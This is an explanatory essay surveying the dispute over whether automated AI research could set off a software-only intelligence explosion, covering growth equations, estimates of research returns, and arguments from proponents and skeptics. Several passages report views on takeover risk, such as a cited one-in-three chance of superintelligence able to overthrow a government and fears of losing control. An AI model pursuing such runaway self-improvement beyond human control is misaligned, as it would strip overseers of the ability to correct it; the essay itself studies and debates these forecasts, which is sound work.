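# The dispute over a software-only intelligence explosion: where proponents and skeptics disagree

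## What a software-only intelligence explosion is and how the feedback loop works

A software-only intelligence explosion ("software explosion" for short) is a hypothetical runaway in AI progress. AI systems take over the work of improving AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and each round of improvement comes faster than the last, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. "Software" here means everything that makes an AI system better except hardware: algorithms, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools or work with other models. Researchers who have studied much the same data disagree about whether a software explosion can happen, but many of them use the same equation, which an economist first wrote down to explain how research drives growth.

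### Where AI progress comes from

The simplest way to build a better AI system is to use more compute, the processing power used for training, running and experimenting on AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give GPT-3 as an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the standard statement of the hypothesis. GPT-3 was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text.

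Better software gets more out of the same chips. Researchers call this software efficiency, and it doubles when the same result needs half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling of efficiency about every nine months. Physical compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, the usual measure of how much has gone into a model. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes that chips and software have contributed about equally to recent progress.

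Some software advances improve what AI can do as well as saving compute. The extra training that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT made it far better at holding a useful conversation, and nobody has a good way to quantify that improvement. Davidson and Houlden therefore count any advance as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

Research effort, the third source of progress, works through the other two, because researchers devise, implement and test the changes that improve software or chips. This requires both cognitive labour, which is the thinking, and experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test ideas. Until recently, people did nearly all of the thinking. Once AI systems do it, software progress enlarges the research workforce, which then produces more software progress in a feedback loop.

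The software-only hypothesis deliberately holds hardware fixed. In a wider version, AI also designs better chips, helps build the factories that make them, or earns the money to buy more of them. Those feedback loops might drive an explosion too, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware gains usually wait on manufacturing and building cycles that last years, whereas an improved AI system can return to AI research almost immediately. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, while finding a better way to pretrain a model takes months and improving the program around an existing model can take seconds.

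The old objection that nobody could build chips fast enough for a runaway doesn't apply to the software-only hypothesis. But the hypothesis needs a stronger premise, that software gains alone can keep the loop going. Hardly anyone expects the supply of chips to stay fixed. Forethought treats the fixed stock as a simplifying assumption, and argues that growing hardware would make an explosion of some kind more likely. The distinction also matters for policy, because many proposals for governing AI track chips or set thresholds of training compute, and rapid software progress would make such thresholds out of date.

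### From Good's argument to growth models

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". "Unquestionably" was too strong, because better designers produce runaway progress only if they improve faster than the next improvement gets harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues show that Good's conclusion does not follow if diminishing returns are steep enough.

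The first attempts to put the argument into equations concerned hardware. Ord traces them to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the research that made computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and computing speed would go to infinity after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed would still reach infinity in a finite time if it grew with the square of the machines' generation number instead of exponentially, but not if it grew linearly.

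In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many modest innovations spread over many firms, with no project pulling far ahead of the rest of the economy. Neither had much data on machine learning to draw on. When Yudkowsky restated his case in 2013, he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and left open whether the explosion would take seconds, years or something in between. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Anders Sandberg surveyed growth models in 2013, including Hanson's, and concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes probable if human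 or artificial minds become cheap to copy.

Economists took up the question in 2017, when Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth explode. Quantitative work on AI progress itself followed in the 2020s. Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff combined existing estimates of the compute that transformative AI would need with a growth model to forecast how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of human cognitive work to nearly all of it. That model included chips and spending. In 2025, Eth and Davidson removed both and asked what software could do alone, and most of the present dispute is about their answer. The 2026 article by Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, brought the question to a much wider audience.

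### The law of motion

Forethought illustrates the loop with a deliberately crude model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling would also take three quarters as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total.

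Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the first, progress slows because difficulty grows faster than the workforce. The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The standard equation makes the same comparison in a more general form. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. Applied to AI it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F^λ

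Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and F is research input, the amount of research under way at a given moment. The formula omits a constant that only sets the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) · F^λ, which determines how long software efficiency takes to double.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord calls this the fishing-out effect. If β is 1 and the research team stays the same size, the growth rate halves whenever software doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Most fields show a similar effect. Firms and governments have had to keep adding researchers to maintain a steady rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

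The exponent λ describes how well research divides among people working at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes." Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for any particular value. At 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 50% faster, and a tenfold increase makes it only about four times as fast.

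The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Over a year, two hundred people supply twice as much input as one hundred, but hiring the second hundred does not immediately double cumulative input, which grows only as people work.

When λ = 1, moving the powers of A to one side of the equation and adding up over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to all the research done so far. Software efficiency therefore grows as total research raised to the power 1/β, which is r. For other values of λ, the relation holds as long as software efficiency and research input both grow at steady exponential rates, and r is then the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research input. Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from the record of human research, before any AI has taken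 over the work. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

AI research may not follow this equation. Forethought supports it by citing many technologies, including transistors and solar panels, whose cost has fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, though production is not the same as research. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below what an explosion would involve. Taken literally, the equation also implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in finite time, but some problems can't be solved until others have been.

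### Why r = 1 is the threshold

While people do the research, F grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every research task that people at an AI company do, F rises in proportion to A. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

The step from greater efficiency to greater research capacity is straightforward when a company can run models with less compute, because it can then run more of them. When it can train models with less compute, it gets smarter models rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that research capacity rises in step with training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, this assumption understates the effect.

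Substituting F = kA into the law of motion, with k a constant, gives:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β), where c is another constant. Each doubling of software doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β and falls if β is larger. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1, where the two effects cancel and software grows exponentially at a constant rate.

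Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which equals 2^(λ(1/r−1)). If λ = 1 and r = 2, this multiple is 2^(−1/2), or about 0.71, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 3.4 times as long as the first. If r is instead 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Software then improves by the same absolute amount every month, so its percentage growth rate falls. The table shows the total time taken by a given number of doublings, in units of the first doubling.

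| Doublings completed | Software efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 times | 1.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 times | 2.8 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 3.3 | 10 | 1,023 |

If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over three months at r = 2, ten months at r = 1, and about 85 years at r = 0.5. A lower λ with the same r lengthens the timetable but doesn't change whether progress speeds up or slows down. With λ = 0.5 and r = 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, so an unlimited number of doublings would take about 6.3 times as long as the first.

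The sources use the symbol r differently. Davidson and Houlden lower r to account for experiment compute, a second research input that does not grow with the AI workforce. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1 but takes different values everywhere else. The r = 2 column above would be r = 1.5 in Ord's notation.

Nobody takes the infinity at the end of the r = 2 series literally. A fixed amount of compute can deliver only so much, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. Ord adds that feedback takes time. The law of motion treats it as continuous, as if every small improvement took effect the moment an AI found it. In practice, a new system must first be designed, trained and tested, and frontier training runs can last three months or more. Ord proves that if each trip round the loop has any minimum duration, software cannot reach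 infinity in finite time, no matter how much each trip adds.

Growth can still be faster than exponential under that condition. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortens the loop from human to machine pace, settle into a very fast but steady exponential once the loop can get no shorter, and then level off. Under the definition used here, the explosion would end when the steady phase began, even though progress would then be at its fastest. Forethought thinks the loop can shrink considerably before then, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a bigger model.

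### Speeding up research and setting off a runaway

AI can speed up research a great deal without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI tools make every researcher three times as productive and then stop improving. F triples once and the growth rate jumps by a factor of 3^λ, but progress then faces the same rising difficulty as before. For growth to run away, the progress that the tools help make must keep improving the tools by enough to outpace that difficulty. Feedback on its own is common and doesn't always lead to a runaway. For example, engineers design chips on computers that run on earlier chips, but chip design has not run away.

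Partial automation weakens the loop, which the simple formula doesn't show. If research still needs people for some steps, doubling the AI workforce less than doubles F, and r > 1 is no longer enough for progress to accelerate. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

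Authors also differ over how fast progress must accelerate to count as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case in which progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, which is close to what most parties to the software dispute have in mind. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less, so very gentle acceleration would not qualify.

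Davidson and Houlden use separate parameters for the initial jump in the pace of software progress and for any later acceleration. They imagine that AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would immediately run at 2 to 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on r.

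Someone who is confident that r is below 1 can reject the software explosion and still expect very rapid progress in the year after full automation. Forethought works through a case in which software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress becomes sluggish. If r = 3, the doublings speed up instead, taking 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

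## The case that AI could set off an explosion through software alone

The proponents' argument has five premises. First, AI research is work that a computer can do. Second, researchers can measure whether it succeeds. Third, once AI systems do the research, every software improvement enlarges the workforce. Fourth, past research has been productive enough that a growing workforce can more than make up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Fifth, today's chips could run much better software than they do now. Forethought's 2025 statement of the argument focused on the third and fourth premises. Writers in 2026, who could point to much stronger AI systems, have said more about why AI should be able to do the research at all.

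### The premises

Forethought starts from AI systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Remote work is a sensible standard because AI researchers mostly read papers, write code, start experiments in distant data centres and study the results on a screen. None of that requires a laboratory or a robot. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work, since they have unmatched data on how their staff do research and a strong commercial reason to try. Critics generally accept that the work is digital, but they dispute whether AI can do all of it, including choosing which questions to pursue.

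AI research also gives quick feedback. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the resulting model does better, whereas biologists may have to wait for slower, noisier and more expensive real-world results. This premise is contested too, because the results that are easiest to measure may not be the most important.

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can then run a very large workforce of copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that this workforce would probably number hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected many millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of AI software research, but the vast majority of them don't work on the most advanced systems.

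Chan and colleagues more recently estimated that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. OpenAI's compute for running models can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and models produced about 500,000 tokens on average on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

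Both estimates assume that one copy of the AI does about as much as one good researcher and costs roughly as much to run as today's systems. Forethought warns that this could be untrue at first. If the earliest systems need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But Forethought argues that better software would soon lower the running costs. According to Chan and colleagues, at the current pace of efficiency gains the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

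Critics mostly accept that the number of AI researchers would be huge, but they question how much the extra thinking would help if the compute for experiments stays fixed. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation would shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

Whether the doublings then keep getting shorter depends on r, the returns to software research, and this is the most contested premise. Forethought relies on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which put r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate covers only savings in training compute. Developers also improve models after training, and some advances give AI abilities it did not have before. Forethought thinks each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of about 1 to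 4.

It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2, because compute grew quickly during the period the data cover. Researchers could therefore run more experiments every year and pick the easy ideas that appeared at each new scale of training. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have no new scales to exploit, and they could run more experiments only if each one used less compute. The final range includes values above and below the threshold of 1, and the adjustments that produced it are rough judgements, larger than the gap between the measured 1.4 and the threshold.

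An explosion also requires that software have plenty of room to improve. Forethought sees no good reason to think software's limit is just above human ability. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, which doesn't make them the cleverest possible. The first AI systems able to take over AI research will also probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses from birth to adulthood, so AI should have room to learn more efficiently. Since r must fall as software nears its limit, Forethought concludes that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, while the limit is still far off. Nearly everyone agrees that some room remains, but estimates of how much vary enormously.

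Forethought also answers two objections to its argument. The first is that each new model takes months to train, which Forethought expects to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The second is that compute for experiments is scarce. Forethought replies that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once it has produced its useful results, or work on improvements that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

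Forethought concludes that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't deliberately slow it down, but that nobody can be confident either way.

### Mathematics as a preview

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to the argument late. For a year and a half he had been saying that AI systems lacked basic learning abilities, which limited their usefulness. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

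Evidence from inside AI companies had influenced him, and so had AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that a year later models could solve almost no high-school competition problems. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026 it was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously attempted. That autumn, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

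Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why language models that knew so much about so many fields never connected ideas across them to make discoveries. They now do so routinely in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so a system can try a very large number of approaches and keep the one that works.

Proving things is only part of what mathematicians do. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord points out that people have been automating mathematics for more than a century. He grants that current AI systems are starting to automate proof, but writes that "there is currently very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or discover profound new areas of mathematics. Patel agrees that progress has come disproportionately where answers are easy to check, as in the search for counterexamples, but replies that AI solved a Millennium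 Prize problem without the abilities that Ord finds missing.

He also argues that those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing group theory was worth far more than learning how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. Working through a long list of minor conjectures would do relatively little for mathematics, but Patel thinks the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable, because every small improvement that works makes the models better.

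His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, introduced in a 2017 paper. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, has a half-finished essay on how someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw directly on distant parts of a text, and had seen that it could help run many training calculations at once. On this account, the field had the main parts and was slow to put them together. Patel thinks current AI systems are very persistent and very good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

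In his reconstruction, Douglas knows from hindsight which parts to combine, while a researcher in 2015 faced many other combinations that would have led nowhere. An AI system could try them all only if each trial took little compute. Checking a finished proof usually takes very little, but checking a new network design means training a network. The analogy with mathematics therefore depends partly on how much can be learned from small training runs.

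Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, objected that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that the field already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training. He adds that improvements to learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. His example is the transformer, which researchers developed for translation and later found just as useful for generating text and images.

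Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He thinks AI has to be good at AI research, but not at most jobs, before the feedback loop starts. He expects systems with that one skill to make as much progress in a year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. AI would be as broadly capable as a person only at the end of that year.

### The September 2026 paper

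Chan and colleagues make a more cautious case. Their paper has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. The author list shows how far Forethought's argument has spread among senior researchers, but the paper is not an independent check on that argument because Eth and Davidson are also authors.

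The authors expect AI to automate much more of AI research over the next few years, and say that policymakers should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. Since 2024, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled about every three months. If the trend holds, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete projects that would take a human expert several months.

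They then calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, as recent ones have, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

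The calculation is optimistic in leaving out any shortage of compute or data, but conservative in leaving out the jump in pace that millions of new researchers might bring on the first day. A λ above 1 is unusual, since it means that researchers speed one another up instead of slowing one another down. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, reaching ten times today's pace would take about three years.

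Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the steps have little support. Two of the three estimates of r behind the calculation have 90% intervals that extend below 1. They call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they must. For tasks that resist automation, they rely on a model in which AI speeds up hardware research as well as software research, so it supports the software-only case only indirectly. They know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

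They conclude that a software explosion has "a coherent pathway" consistent with the evidence so far, but accept the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that automation is still too weak to start one. The Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) was less careful. Olson first wrote that, according to the paper, self-improving models "will create" an explosion, and noted further down that its authors consider one far from certain.

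### Expecting an explosion and preparing for one

Daniel Kokotajlo holds the strong version of the view. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Once it accelerates, he expects present weaknesses, such as the huge amounts of data that models need to learn, to disappear fairly quickly.

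His colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have also moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of a report on faster progress inside Anthropic. That report is more direct evidence about how soon AI will take over the research than about whether r will exceed 1 afterwards.

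The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is nearly as alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano wants developers to pause work on frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement.

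Other proponents, including Forethought and Chan and colleagues, argue only that an explosion is plausible and dangerous enough for governments to prepare now. The September paper asks policymakers to consider making companies report how far they have automated their research, and to develop ways of slowing it if necessary. That advice could be right even if an explosion is unlikely, so showing that r is probably below 1 would not refute it.

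The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between the two groups. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He wants plans that would work whether or not it arrives in 2027. Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher who opposed Kokotajlo in the conversation with Patel, gives a software explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years and agrees that the world needs a plan for it.

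## The case that software progress would slow down instead, and where the two sides part

Nearly all skeptics accept that AI already helps to improve AI. Some doubt that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research. Others grant full automation but expect each round of improvement to bring less than the one before. Still others think the evidence is too thin for anyone to be confident of an explosion. Many skeptics combine these doubts, but new evidence can settle one without settling the others. For example, an AI that could replace every researcher at OpenAI would refute the doubt about automation but be little evidence on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

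### Doubts about full automation

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has helped train open language models, published *Lossy self-improvement* in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026. He accepts that AI is automating engineering and will go on to automate routine model research, such as choosing the settings for a training run. Agents can already run experiments by themselves to reduce a single error score. But a leading developer has to improve many things at once, and people don't always find a higher-scoring model more useful. Lambert attributes over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, to the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without spoiling the model's other abilities. He thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together, a skill that benchmarks built around one score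 barely measure.

During his PhD, from 2017 to 2022, he also saw many people place similarly high hopes in AutoML, software that searches automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to take work away from top AI researchers any time soon.

Lambert had made a related argument about data in April 2025, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to the *AI 2027* scenario. He wrote that much of the progress in training comes from people exploring data and following hunches. When he worked on the open Tülu 3 models, the team found that a small set of artificial examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find. An agent told to raise the mathematics score would have had no obvious reason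 to try those examples.

Parts of Lambert's 2025 essay have held up poorly. He saw no sign that language models would follow AlphaGo, which became far better at Go than any human by training in that one narrow domain, and he doubted that practice on coding problems would lead to discoveries. Eighteen months later, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. However, he had argued that AlphaGo got so far because it dealt only with Go, which has a simple test of success, and that AI research has no such test. Mathematics does have one, because proofs can be checked, so the recent results count against his forecast more than against his reasoning.

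Some people who use AI at work are also skeptical. When Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, a reader called Jim asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day. Jim said he did, and that he saw no sign of it. Patel agrees that today's models can't take over all white-collar work. But he expects AI to master AI research first, so Jim's experience is evidence against his prediction only if the same weaknesses also hold AI back in research.

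Ege Erdil, who worked at the research group Epoch AI and the start-up Mechanize before joining Google DeepMind, has long expected automation to come much later than Kokotajlo does. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he recalled debating timelines with Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra in November 2023. Kokotajlo's timeline was the shortest, Cotra's was roughly three times as long, and Erdil's was roughly three times as long as Cotra's. In 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI able to do literally everything a remote worker can do would arrive around 2045. His median date for full automation is now 2040.

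### Why the loop might lose strength

Lambert argues that a runaway rests on three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the process loses no efficiency as it goes on. He thinks friction undermines all three, and calls what remains "lossy self-improvement". He expects that progress will look, in hindsight, more like a straight line than an exponential. Lambert doesn't specify what the line would measure. If it is software efficiency, the standard equation gives a straight line when λ = 1 and r = 0.5, well below the threshold for a runaway.

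The friction that worries him most is that extra AI workers add less and less. Copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas, and somebody has to give them all something useful to do. The Interconnects essay illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If N workers can share a fraction p of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

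1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If workers can divide 90% of a research project among themselves, ten of them finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed ten, however many workers are added. A low λ in the standard equation is less restrictive, because it sets no upper limit on the speedup.

Lambert describes a researcher who gains a great deal by handing subtasks to three or four AI agents. Some people could get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think up 300 or 400 tasks every day, and he expects AI managers to have the same difficulty. Proponents can reply that under full automation, AI researchers who think much faster than people would also shorten the work that has to happen in sequence. But faster thinking does not make an experiment finish sooner, and Lambert says the final bottleneck is the time needed to run experiments,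 along with the intuition of the best few researchers.

He gives less weight to company politics. People will still decide who gets computing resources, and he doubts they would let AI systems experiment unsupervised with billions of dollars' worth. He says this would slow improvement only slightly. Executives could also lift the restriction if they thought the returns were high enough.

In 2025 Lambert also argued from how companies allocate their compute. He reasoned that if a little more compute for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority. Yet Meta had used only 16,000 of its 400,000 graphics chips to train Llama 3. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that needs money for next year's chips has to sell products this year, even if it expects large gains from research.

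Both of his essays quote Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. The supporting evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. Interconnects concedes that this may be an extreme case. The evidence also doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that ideas get harder to find. The patent record comes from a time when inventions did not automatically add inventors, as they would with an automated research workforce.

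Ramez Naam, a science-fiction novelist and technology forecaster who predicted the collapse in solar power prices, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be about 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He writes that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive AI statistics. He sees no sign of a runaway so far, and keeping up the pace has taken exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. If he is right, companies could get a great deal of help from AI and still see no acceleration.

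Naam bases his diagram of the loop's strength on a model by Cunningham and colleagues, which treats AI progress as a chain of causes leading from better AI to more research and back to better AI. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the effect grows when its cause grows by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. A loop with a strength of 1 only just sustains itself, and Naam estimates that today's loop has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At that strength, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 1–2%, followed by smaller and smaller gains, for a total of 11–12.5% including the original 10%.

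This is good evidence that no explosion is under way, but people still do much of the research whose feedback it measures. If AI took over their work, at least one part of the feedback loop would get stronger. To show that the loop would still fade after full automation, Naam has to rely on the claim that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, which is the dispute over r again. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a possibility that fits Lambert's view, in which AI keeps improving on AI research benchmarks but improves little at broader, economically valuable work.

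Ord's proof also gives skeptics some support. It shows that progress can't become infinite in finite time if each cycle of the feedback loop has a minimum duration, though this rules out only the most extreme kind of explosion.

Naam still expects AI to progress extremely rapidly compared with almost any other technology. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and says he could be the next to do so. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog Noahpinion, is agnostic. He doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion. But it would matter to people who fear losing control of AI, since a slower route to 2040 would give them more time to prepare.

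### Doubts about the evidence

Much of the best data on how AI affects research belongs to companies with a stake in the results. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies develop similar techniques. When Salvaggio wrote, Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

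The redactions and the share sale mean that outsiders can't check the evidence that persuaded METR most, though neither shows that METR's estimate is wrong. Naam also asks for better data, and Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could make and share fairly easily. Even complete data on today's teams of people and AI would leave some doubt about what happens when AI does the work without people.

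### Kokotajlo and Erdil

The clearest direct exchange between the two sides is the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil that Patel published on 27 November 2026. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. When asked why he thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, Erdil said he differed from Kokotajlo mainly over the "software-only singularity".

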